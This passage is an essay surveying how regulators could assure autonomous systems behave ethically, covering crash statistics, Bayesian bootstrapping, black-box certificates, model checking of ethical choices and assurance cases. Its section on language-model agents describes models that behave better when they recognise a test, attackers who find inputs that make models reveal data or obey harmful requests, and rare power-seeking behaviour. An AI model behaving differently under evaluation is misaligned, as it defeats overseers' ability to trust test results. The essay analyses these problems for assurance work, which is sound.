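The intervals understate the uncertainty in the human figures. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury figures by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison doesn't use this adjustment and still shows a reduction of 82%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the adjustment. Waymo made these calculations itself, but it took its crash data from reports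 it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the work.

At the death rate Kalra and Paddock use, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing at 95% confidence that Waymo's cars do no worse. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. That national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's figures cover only surface streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

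Indirect evidence makes a lower death rate likely. Crashes causing serious injury or death fell by 95%, and a car that avoids nearly all serious crashes would be unlikely to have more than its share of fatal ones. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation can contain only the dangers its designers thought of. When Waymo announced its latest figures in September 2026, it called its data "unequivocal", which is fair for injuries but too strong for deaths.

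The record also pools every version of the software, although passengers ride with the current one. Separating the versions would leave too few crashes to assess each. Comparing the latest figures with Waymo's figures to December 2025 gives some idea of recent performance. Over the six months between them, the number of serious crashes expected from human drivers rose from about 38 to about 58, while Waymo's count stayed at about three. Some police reports may still be missing from the later count, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks.

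For a regulator interested in ethics, the more serious limit is that the record covers only crashes. A taxi can avoid crashing and still block an ambulance or repeatedly fail to stop for a blind passenger. A claim about such conduct would need a separate count of those events, and the 3/n bound would apply to that count.

### Adding evidence from before the test

A regulator usually knows something about a system before watching it, though the bounds so far assume it knows nothing. Engineers may have proved part of the program correct, or kept it so simple that a serious fault is unlikely. Bayesian statistics can take such knowledge into account. The regulator states how probable each failure rate seems beforehand (the "prior"), then updates those probabilities using the test results.

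A prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but nobody has beliefs that detailed. Two assessors who agree on everything they could put into words may still choose different priors and get very different answers. Littlewood and Strigini give an example of how much the answer can depend on the prior. An observer who wants to end up giving a system an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000, must more or less hold that belief before testing starts.

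In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that evidence can support, instead of inventing the curve. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer among all those consistent with these beliefs. An example of such a belief is the 75% confidence in a limit that the assessor in the first section had before any testing.

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini use this approach in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022), which is mainly about driverless cars. People often introduce a risky system by running a few copies under restrictions and adding more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and his colleagues examine how much confidence this gradual introduction justifies. Their "bootstrapping" uses each period of operation without incident to justify the next, larger one.

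Suppose, for example, that a regulator has studied the design of a care robot and is 90% confident that it has no fault that could make it lock a resident in a room. There is a 10% chance that the design has such a fault, and nobody knows how often the fault would cause a robot to do this. Robots of this design then run for 1,000 hours without locking anyone in. The regulator needs to know the chance that one will lock someone in during the next 1,000 hours.

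The chance of a failure in the next period depends on how often the supposed fault would show itself. If the fault were frequent, it would almost certainly have appeared already. If it were very rare, it would probably not appear in the next period either. The chance of a failure is highest at a rate between these, where a faulty design has about a 49% chance of getting through 1,000 hours. At that rate, the clean period reduces the probability that the design is faulty from 10% to about 5.1%. A faulty design has about a 51% chance of failing in the next period, so the overall chance of a failure is about 2.6%.

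An observer with no prior knowledge would have put that chance at 50%. If the robots also complete the second period without a failure, they will have run for 2,000 hours without one, and the same calculation gives a limit of 2.6% for the next 2,000. The maker can keep doubling the total hours in this way as long as no failure occurs. Ten doublings take the robots from 1,000 hours to about a million, and at the start of each stage the chance of a failure during that stage is no more than 2.6%.

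Most of this confidence comes from the prior. If the regulator had been only 50% confident that the fault was absent, the limit would be 17% per stage, and at 99% it would be 0.25%. Bootstrapping therefore suits a robot whose rules an inspector can read, because the inspection can justify a strong initial belief. It suits a language-model agent much less well, because the model picks each word at random according to probabilities that are rarely exactly zero. A regulator could hardly be 90% confident that such an agent will never disclose a secret. The regulator could instead start from a belief that disclosure is extremely rare, but would need good evidence for that too.

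The method also exposes residents in the early stages to risk so that later ones can be safer. The mathematics cannot determine whether it is acceptable to ask this of them.

### Levy and Perl's statistical certificate

Prior evidence of this sort often depends on looking inside the system, and a regulator may have no access to a company's model. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. A public authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of input variation the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system's failure probability is below that limit.

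RoMA examines how a neural network (a program that learns from examples) responds to small random changes in a single input. Given a picture of a pedestrian, it creates many altered copies and runs them through the network. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and transforms them mathematically if they don't. It uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for a random selection of inputs, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

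Dividing the process into two stages improves on vague requirements because the authority has to publish a number before anyone tests, and a competitor or critic can repeat the test against the same number. A later section discusses who should choose the number. The doubts concern the second stage.

RoMA's reported accuracy is good for ordinary purposes, but not for the limit of one failure in a billion that Levy and Perl use in their main example, an emergency braking system. On networks of 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values. On a language model given text with typing errors, it estimated the proportion of stable answers at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times larger than the limit. A tool with errors of this size could not distinguish a system that fails once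 in a billion cases from one that fails once in 1,000.

RoMA could in principle be more accurate for very rare failures, but only if the bell curve holds far from the centre. A one-in-a-billion failure corresponds to a score about six standard deviations above the average, and a test with a few thousand copies will contain no scores that high. RoMA therefore relies on the curve keeping its shape where there is no data. Other curves look almost identical near the centre but differ greatly far from it. For example, a t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is hard to tell from a bell curve in a sample of a few hundred scores, but it makes a score more than six standard deviations above the average about 400 times as likely.

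Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption often fails for language models. When the changes are random typing errors, the scores frequently don't follow a bell curve even after the transformation, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. They suggest testing other changes for which the curve does fit, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. This may make a certificate possible, but it wouldn't cover the typing errors that users will still make.

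Under Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, has a probability of at most e^(−2nm²) of exceeding the true value by a margin of m or more. The same limit applies to falling below it by that margin. Levy and Perl say that a developer can use the inequality to calculate the sample size for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. Setting m to one in a billion gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which a computer would need 73 years to test at a billion images per second.

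Most of this burden comes from the choice of formula. Hoeffding's inequality works for averages of any size and doesn't make use of the rarity of failures. Counting failures and finding none would require 4.6 billion samples, about 500 million times fewer. That is still a great many, and somebody would have to ensure that they represented real roads. For a limit of one failure in 100, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23,000 samples and a count that finds no failures requires 459, so a certificate of this kind is practical for modest limits.

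Two other gaps would remain even with unlimited computing power. gRoMA starts only from inputs that the network classifies correctly. If a braking system fails to recognise one pedestrian in 50 on a clear day, the calculation leaves those pedestrians out, and the certificate covers only how reliably the system goes on recognising the others. Also, the limit of one in a billion is per hour, while the tools measure failures per image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 in an hour, so if every misread image could cause a failure, the rate per image would have to be 36,000 times lower than one in a billion.

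Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it. They also exclude fairness and deliberate attacks from the certificate. The exclusion of fairness matters a great deal for ethical requirements, because the tools measure whether a system's answers stay the same under small changes, and a hiring program that consistently rejected women would be stable by that measure.

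### Where language-model agents break the assumptions

The 3/n bound and its more elaborate relatives rest on a few shared assumptions:

- The trials resemble the situations that the system will meet in use.
- The trials are independent of one another.
- The system in use is the one that was tested, and it behaves the same way in both settings.

A flight computer comes fairly close to meeting them. A language-model agent puts all of them under strain.

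It is difficult to test an agent under the conditions in which it will be used, because people ask it for almost anything. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, observes that developers usually measure reliability on examples set aside from the collection they trained on, while real use brings examples from elsewhere. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording or layout that kept the meaning made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests in 5–20% of cases. Good test results with one phrasing may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will respond to another.

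Hostile users make the mismatch worse because they search for inputs that cause failures. Suppose an agent reveals private data in response to one in a million ordinary requests. An attacker who finds such a request can send it 1,000 times and publish it for others to use. The failure rate in use then depends on how quickly attackers find weaknesses and how quickly the developer repairs them, which testing a random sample of ordinary requests doesn't measure.

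Trials are not independent when testers generate many of them from a few ideas. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and generates 100 variations of each, it has 10,000 trials. But if the agent tends to pass or fail all the variations of a scenario together, the trials give little more evidence than 100 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate is about three in 100 instead of three in 10,000. Lohn points out that differences between human operators give some protection against the whole workforce failing in the same way. Copies of an agent share their faults, and millions of users may rely on one model, so a fault that appears in one office can appear in every office that uses the agent.

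Updates undermine the assumption that the system stays the same. A new version of the model starts with no record of its own, and the old record is useful only to the extent that someone can show the versions behave alike. The agent can also change while the model stays the same, if the developer edits its standing instructions or connects it to new software. Agents can build up a record faster than cars, since a popular agent may complete millions of tasks in a few days. If its developer checked three million of them before the next update and found no breach, that could support a claim that the breach rate is at most one in a million. The checks would have to be reliable, however, so the cost of judging is again a constraint.

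In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict rare failures without waiting for them to happen. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produces dangerous instructions once in 100,000 answers will look safe in a normal test. The researchers therefore estimate the probability of a bad answer to each request in a sample, rather than recording only whether one occurred. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise predictably as the sample grows, so they extend the trend to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. Their forecasts worked for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the sample, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power.

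This gives developers an early warning that a clean record can't. It is weaker as assurance because it extends a curve beyond the data. RoMA does much the same, but here the researchers checked the forecasts against larger samples. The method also works only for behaviours that somebody has thought to look for, and only if later requests come from the same mixture as the sampled ones, which an attacker's requests do not.

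Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can undermine all these methods. Researchers have found that recent models can tell test conversations from real ones at rates well above chance, though the rates vary widely with the model and the test. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use.

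Suppose an agent recognises 80% of its tests and never misbehaves in those. Only 600 of 3,000 clean trials are then evidence of its ordinary conduct, so they support an upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour of one in 200 instead of one in 1,000. An inspector who doesn't know what share of tests the agent recognises can't make this correction. The limit may be weaker still for serious wrongdoing, which matters most to a regulator, because staged scenarios about it are probably the easiest to recognise.

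More realistic tests make it harder for a system to recognise that it is being tested, but a developer can't easily show that no cue remains. Records of ordinary use avoid this problem because they involve no test. However, someone has to examine users' private conversations to find breaches, and by then the breaches have already harmed people.

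## What formal verification can prove about ethical choices

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Such a proof can rule out a breach before the system reaches anyone's home. It needs no sample of trials, so it doesn't matter how rare the breach would be or whether the system can recognise a test. The best-known method is model checking, the exhaustive search that SLEEC-TK uses to find conflicting rules. If any run of the model breaks the property, engineers can study that run as a counterexample. If none does, the property is certain to hold for the model.

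How useful this certainty is to a regulator depends on what the model includes. In most work on ethical choice, the model includes little beyond the part of the machine that chooses between options.

### An aircraft that ranks its options

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to the ethical choices of an unmanned aircraft. A program called a "rational agent" makes the aircraft's decisions. It keeps a list of beliefs and goals and chooses plans that fit them.

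Such a program is much easier to check than the sensors that supply its beliefs. Dennis's *Verifiable Machine Ethics* gives the example of a robot with two rules: stop if you believe there is an obstacle, and follow a path if you believe there is one. Its camera may produce endlessly many images, but they can lead to only four combinations of these two beliefs. A model checker examines all four and confirms that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle.

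In normal flight, the unmanned aircraft uses plans that obey the Rules of the Air, the code that human pilots follow. Ethical reasoning begins only when no plan applies or the current plan isn't working. The agent then asks a route planner for alternatives, and the planner labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. An ethical policy ranks those concerns by how bad it is to violate them.

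If the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off, the agent turns left, which risks damaging the aircraft (rank 1, the least serious) and the runway lights (rank 2). Turning right would risk damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of staff (rank 3), and going straight on would risk hitting a manned aircraft (rank 4).

The agent compares the most serious concerns first and considers lesser ones only to break a tie. In another example, it runs low on fuel and has to choose between three landing sites. Landing in a field with people in it would violate a concern of rank 5. Landing on an empty road or in a field with power lines would violate one of rank 4, but landing near the power lines would also violate one of rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

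This ordering never trades one rank against another, so risking a single concern of rank 4 is worse than risking any number of concerns of rank 3. The policy also records only whether a plan risks violating a concern, not how likely or how severe the violation would be. A route two metres from a member of staff therefore counts the same as one 50 metres away if the planner labels both as a risk to people. A regulator might object to this, but the objection would not affect a proof that the agent follows the policy.

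Dennis and her colleagues ran the model checker on a case in which another aircraft flies straight at the unmanned one. The Rules of the Air require a turn to the right, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three alternatives:

| Plan | Concerns it risks violating (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | A rule about flying below 500 feet (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

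The model allowed the intruder to appear or disappear at any moment, and each plan to succeed or fail. The researchers checked one property for each of the four concerns. For collision with objects on the ground, φ₃, the property was:

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate(φ₃, φ₄))

Here □ means "always", B means "the agent believes", and φ₄ is collision with an aircraft. In words, whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, it also believes that every other untried plan risks that or something worse. All four properties held. Each check covered 54 states of the model and took 21 to 25 seconds.

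These four properties do not establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice. Suppose turning left has failed, and a badly written agent chooses the emergency landing although it could still return to base. The landing violates everything that returning to base violates, and more. All four properties would still hold, because returning to base risks collision with an aircraft, which each property lists as an acceptable excuse. Dennis and her colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice. An inspector who receives a proof therefore has to read the exact property, since "formally verified" could refer to the weaker properties or the stronger ones.

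In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim the stronger result that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis describes three sets of checks behind this claim. In the first, the plans had no content, and the checker tried every combination of concerns they might violate. With four concerns, each plan has 16 possible sets of violations, so two plans have 256 combinations and three have 4,096. In the second, the plans and their consequences were fixed but their availability varied, and the checker confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in. The third varied whether plans succeeded, as in the intruder example.

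### A robot that simulates its actions

The labels in the early aircraft examples came from planners that the researchers had written for each scenario. A robot in someone's home would have to work out the consequences of its actions for itself. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a small robot that does this by simulating each option before acting.

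In their experiments, a second robot stood in for a person and sometimes walked towards a dangerous object. About once a second, the first robot predicted where each of its options would leave both robots. If every option left the "person" too close to danger, it generated three points where it could block the person's path. A separate decision module then ranked the options by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. The researchers chose these laws because they are simple and well known, not because they recommend them. When human safety conflicted with both obedience and survival, the robot ignored an order and put itself at risk to block the person's path.

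The researchers then used a model checker to examine the decision module. With two options, the model had 1,192 states, and each property took less than a minute to check. With three, they gave up after a week. The number of possible combinations had grown enormously, partly because the model allowed inconsistent comparisons, such as A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. In that case no option is best, and the robot chooses nothing.

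Bremner and colleagues therefore added the assumption that comparisons are consistent, and gave informal proofs that this holds for real distances. The model for three options still had about 1.7 million states, and checking each of the three laws took between 64 and 76 hours. Bremner and colleagues suggested that a monitor could detect violations of such assumptions while the robot is in use, since the proof no longer applies once an assumption fails.

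Checking three options may not be enough, either. In the rescue experiments, the robot chose among five: three points at which it could intercept the person and two objects it could walk to. Bremner and colleagues argue that three are enough because the robot generates three interception points. If all the comparisons are consistent, comparing pairs should find the best of five options just as it does for three, and a mathematician could probably prove this for any number. That proof would be separate from the model checking, though.

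A proof also has to describe the program that runs on the robot. In earlier work on a similar robot, researchers rewrote the decision program in special languages so they could check it, and tested it on a grid of 25 squares. The probabilities they calculated from this model differed greatly from those in the physical experiments. Bremner and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using software to translate the robot's Python code into a model.

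### What the proof takes for granted

The proof shows that, for every combination of beliefs, options and labels in the model, the agent never chooses an option when the policy ranks an available alternative as less unethical. This does not prove that the robot behaves ethically, because the beliefs, the list of options, the labels and the policy are all inputs to the proof, and any of them can be wrong.

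A care robot's policy might rank leaving an injured person without help as worse than disturbing someone's privacy. A man collapses, but the robot's perception system classifies him as lying down to rest. The planner labels "do nothing" as violating no concern and "call an ambulance" as violating his privacy, so the robot does nothing. The proof that the robot chooses the least unethical option given its beliefs and labels is still correct, even though the man gets no help.

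The value of the proof therefore depends on where the errors come from. Suppose that the perception system misses one fall in 50 and that an unverified decision module would mishandle one in 1,000 detected falls. The robot then fails in about 21 falls out of 1,000. A perfect decision module would reduce this to 20.

A mistake in the policy can do even more damage. In the printed code for the brake-failure example, Dennis and colleagues number the concerns in the reverse of the order in their text, so that hitting a manned aircraft has rank 1 and damaging the unmanned one has rank 4. This is probably a slip, because the agent they describe turns left. But an agent that applied the paper's definition to those numbers would go straight on towards the manned aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had followed its policy.

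Bremner and colleagues accept the main limit, which is that nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world. But they write that it is possible to show that the agent acts for the right reasons. Fisher similarly says that verifying the agent establishes what the system tries to do and why, rather than what it does.

Knowing the reasons for a system's choice is still useful. Fisher and colleagues point out that a car may break the speed limit because it has a false belief about the limit, or because it believes that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. A regulator would respond differently to each. If engineers have proved that the decision module follows its policy, an investigator can also concentrate on the module's beliefs and the policy itself when something goes wrong.

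Fisher and colleagues propose dividing autonomous systems into three layers (reactions, rules and principles) and considering certification for each separately. The table shows these layers for the care robot.

| Layer | What it does in a care robot | Main source of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Keeps its balance, avoids furniture, recognises a person on the floor | Testing, simulation and monitoring in use |
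| Rules | Follows explicit instructions, such as when to call for help | Model checking |
| Principles | Chooses by ranked principles when the rules conflict or run out | Model checking of the choice, and human review of the ranking |

The bottom layer, which handles reactions, is hard to model-check because it deals directly with the physical world. Fisher, Collins and colleagues explain in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that the world is continuous and uncertain, so no finite model can represent it accurately and no checker can explore all its possibilities. Engineers can use a simplified model that a checker can handle, but it will probably be wrong somewhere. They can also test the system in many realistic situations or monitor it as it runs. The statistical limits on testing therefore still apply to this layer, even if the layers above it have been formally verified.

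### Checking the policy as well as the choice

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that reading a policy is not enough to judge it, even when its rules and rankings are explicit, and that a program can faithfully apply rules approved by the people affected and still be incorrect. Their example is a smart home that refused to evacuate during a fire.

The home followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that permits an action with both good and bad consequences only if the good outweighs the bad and nothing bad is the means of achieving the good. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Evacuating at night with the lights on was worth 9, so it looked clearly acceptable.

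But people need light to find their way out in the dark, so the lights were a means of reaching safety. Because they had a negative value, the principle ruled out the evacuation. Someone reading the values and the principle separately could easily approve both. A test at noon would also have passed, because nobody needs the lights in daylight.

Dennis and Fisher recommend checking that the program applies its ethical theory correctly and that it makes the right choice in particular scenarios where people agree on the answer. In the home example, they tried to verify that the program always evacuates the home when there is a fire, whatever else is true. This requires less foresight than an ordinary test, because somebody has to think of a fire but the model checker then covers fires by day and by night automatically.

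The researchers who built the system could not agree on how to fix the fault. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards attaching the negative value to electricity consumption. Consumption is a side effect of having the lights on, not the means of escape, so the principle would permit the evacuation.

Values may also need to change with the circumstances, which creates more places where mistakes can go unnoticed. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, describes a home where a program decides whether to switch off a light. Having the lights off is worth +1. Poor visibility is worth −10 in the evening but 0 at night, when people are asleep. Switching off the light is therefore worth −9 in the evening and +1 at night, so the program leaves it on in the evening and turns it off at night. Each set of values has a condition, such as "it is night", and the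 program loads the matching set before it reasons.

Users of this system can set the values for different contexts, perhaps while it is running. In one of the examples, safety is worth +50 and being awake at night is worth −1 to the residents. Suppose a light sleeper changes the −1 to −60. In its utilitarian mode, the home adds up the values, so a night evacuation would be worth 50 − 60 − 1 for electricity, or −11. Doing nothing would be worth 0, so the home would not wake anyone if there were a fire. Dennis and colleagues propose using model checking to confirm that key values, such as safety, hold in every context. If the home ran such a check whenever someone changed a setting, it could reject this change. A regulator could then leave most settings to the user and still require proof that no setting disables the evacuation.

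### Proofs about learned networks

The care robot's perception system is a neural network, which the method described so far does not cover. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks directly, but this quickly becomes harder as the networks get larger.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verification method they tested on neural networks for an unmanned aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 neurons and took in five numbers, including the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft. One property they checked was that the network should not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

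Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or zero if it is not ("off"). If someone fixes which neurons are on and off, the network reduces to linear equations, and a computer can quickly check whether they allow a violation. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. Reluplex was useful because it could avoid checking most of them.

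No method is likely to verify every network quickly. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can confirm that a given input breaks the property by running the network once, but finding such an input, or showing that none exists, may take time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. This is because neurons can imitate the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", so for any logical puzzle of a standard kind, someone can build a network in which an input breaks the property exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method that worked on every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

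Verification tools have since handled much larger networks, mostly for image recognition, but the properties they prove are usually narrower. A typical one is that small changes to the brightness of the pixels in one picture won't change the network's answer. The proof doesn't establish that the original answer was right, and it applies only to that picture.

Besides size, another obstacle is the lack of a formal definition of what the network must detect. "Straight ahead and approaching" is easy to express as limits on angles and speeds, but nobody knows how to express "a person has collapsed" as limits on the brightness of pixels, which is why engineers trained a network to recognise it. A proof that the care robot's network always recognises a collapse would need such a definition. Without one, engineers rely on statistical estimates and tests on labelled images.

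Both problems are extreme for a language-model agent. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and parts of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages that are 100 tokens long. Most properties a regulator would care about, such as "does not manipulate the user", have no mathematical definition.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious role for proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system can be built with machine learning.

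Unlike the proof in the aircraft study, this proof would cover consequences. For a care robot, the world model might describe how people fall and how often the camera misses them. The specification might require that, for each fall, the chance of someone lying on the floor without help for more than ten minutes be below one in 10,000. Perception errors would then make it harder for the robot to meet the specification, whereas the earlier proofs left them out of the model.

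Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that such proofs can establish much about the physical world, because a proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Fisher, Collins and colleagues had already made a similar point about robots. A care robot's world model would have to include residents, visitors, pets and loose carpets, and somebody would have to show by observation that it represents them well enough. Confidence in the robot can't exceed confidence in that evidence.

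One reply is that a world model can be useful without being accurate, as long as it errs on the side of caution. Suppose a resident never moves faster than two metres a second. Engineers can model him as able to move in any direction at up to that speed, and prove that the robot will never hit him, whichever path he takes. However, this caution limits what the robot can do. If it needs one second to stop, it has to keep more than two metres away from him while it is moving, so it could not pass him in a corridor or help him out of a chair.

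This reply is much stronger for physical safety than for ethics. A robot that is unsure whether it will hit someone can usually stop, and stopping is usually safe. Many ethical requirements have no such default. A specification that forbids the robot to disclose anything about the resident's health would protect his confidences, but it would also stop the robot from telling a paramedic about his allergy. Making one requirement stricter here breaks another, so designers can't make up for an uncertain specification by adding a margin. People would still have to decide what the robot may disclose and to whom, and they would again face the earlier difficulties with wording requirements.

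The proposal is therefore most promising where people can state the harm in physical terms and the surroundings are fairly simple. A warehouse robot that must not crush anyone meets both conditions much better than an AI companion that must not exploit someone's loneliness.

### Whether mathematics rules out verification

Some writers argue that verifying advanced AI is impossible in principle. One version of the argument relies on Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation. According to this theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

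No program can decide, for every possible care robot program, whether the robot will ever drop its owner. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, we could write a robot program that keeps the robot still while it runs P, then makes it drop its owner if P finishes. The robot would drop its owner if and only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, uses a similar proof to argue that no general method can decide whether a superintelligent machine would harm people.

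The argument is valid, but a regulator doesn't need a checker that works on every program. A useful checker can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and the regulator can refuse approval unless the answer is "safe". This gives developers a reason to write programs the checker can handle. Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, defend designing systems to be checkable from the start. The aircraft's decision module is a small example. Its model had 54 states, and the checker visited all of them.

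Rice's theorem also does little to limit the verification of programs that are certain to finish. A neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each output, so if its answers have a maximum length, one could in principle check it by trying every input, though the obstacle would then be the time required.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) bases an impossibility claim partly on this obstacle, arguing that verifying the safety of a sufficiently flexible system is coNP-complete. This is the counterpart of the result by Katz and colleagues, which concerns finding a bad input rather than proving that none exists. Yao also argues that society tolerates less error as systems become more capable of causing harm, so the proof must meet a stricter standard while checking takes more computation.

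These results concern the worst case. They show that any fast checker will fail on some systems in a broad class, if the usual belief about such problems is correct, but not that it will fail on a particular system. Katz and colleagues proved that their problem was NP-complete and, in the same paper, verified useful properties of real networks. Yao also counts a system as safe only if someone has proved that it won't cause a catastrophe on any possible input. A regulator who accepts a small, stated failure rate under stated operating conditions asks for less, though Yao maintains that tolerating some error doesn't remove the difficulty.

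Yao also argues that safe policies have "measure zero", meaning that a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. Developers don't pick policies at random, so this doesn't rule out building a safe one. For comparison, a random number between zero and one is almost certain not to be exactly one half, but anyone can choose one half deliberately. Yao's argument does give a reason to distrust training alone as a route to perfect safety, because training searches a huge space of policies without a proof to guide it.

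Yao's conclusion that no AI system can be "safety-critical" in the engineering sense goes too far. It rests on the premise that developers use machine learning only where they can't list all the rules for good behaviour. Even then, they may be able to list some things the system must never do. For example, they could easily write "never unlock the medicine cabinet without the nurse's code" for a system that keeps an old man company, even though they couldn't write down every rule for being a good companion.

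Yao's list of ways forward includes limiting a system's capability so that verification remains feasible. Developers can apply that limit to one part of a system and leave the rest powerful. For example, a language-model agent that pays bills could send every payment through a small, separate program that accepts only approved accounts and amounts below £100. A model checker could prove that the program allows only payments that meet both conditions, whatever the language model does. Engineers would also have to make sure that the agent has no other way to move money. The program can't check what the agent says to its user, so it would still allow a payment below £100 to a new account that the agent had frightened the user into approving.

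## How an assurance case argues that a system is ethically acceptable

A regulator would need more than the proof about payments to approve the bill-paying agent. It would also need tests to measure how often the agent frightens its users, and judgement to decide how much pressure is too much. An assurance case is a structured argument that combines proofs, test results and judgements to support one claim about a system.

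### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case breaks a top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The context defines the claim's terms and where it applies. The argument gives the reasons why the sub-claims or evidence are enough to support the claim. The table shows a small case for the bill-paying agent and names each part in two common notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

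| Part | Example | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Users pay only what they owe and have freely agreed to pay | Goal | Claim |
| Context | Current software, household bills, a definition of "freely" | Context | Usually part of the claim |
| Argument | A payment can go wrong only if it bypasses the checks or the user approves it under pressure | Strategy | Argument |
| Sub-claims | No payment bypasses the checks; the agent does not pressure users | Goals | Claims |
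| Evidence | A model-checking result; 3,000 judged conversations | Solutions | Evidence |

Writing the argument down lets a reader look for gaps in it. This agent might misread a bill for £19 as £91, and the user might approve the payment without looking. Neither sub-claim covers that mistake, so the argument fails even if all the evidence is sound.

*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's word "warrant" for the assumption that links evidence to a claim. Suppose a developer claims that its model is fair because engineers trained it under a mathematical fairness constraint, and supplies the results as evidence. The results support the claim only if the constraint suits the task, so the developer has to defend that assumption too.

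Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s, and the London consultancy Adelard developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Authors usually draw an argument in either notation as a branching diagram with the main claim at the top. The choice of notation matters much less than the quality of the argument.

Safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, spread partly because of accidents. In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led Britain's offshore industry to adopt safety cases, in which an operator must argue that its own installation is acceptably safe. Safety cases have critics, discussed in the next section, but regulators in defence, aviation and healthcare now often use them in approval decisions.

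### A robo-taxi service under PRAISE

*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from safety to ethics as a whole. Its template, PRAISE, is a set of claims that a developer fills in for a particular system. The paper illustrates it with an imagined driverless taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide.

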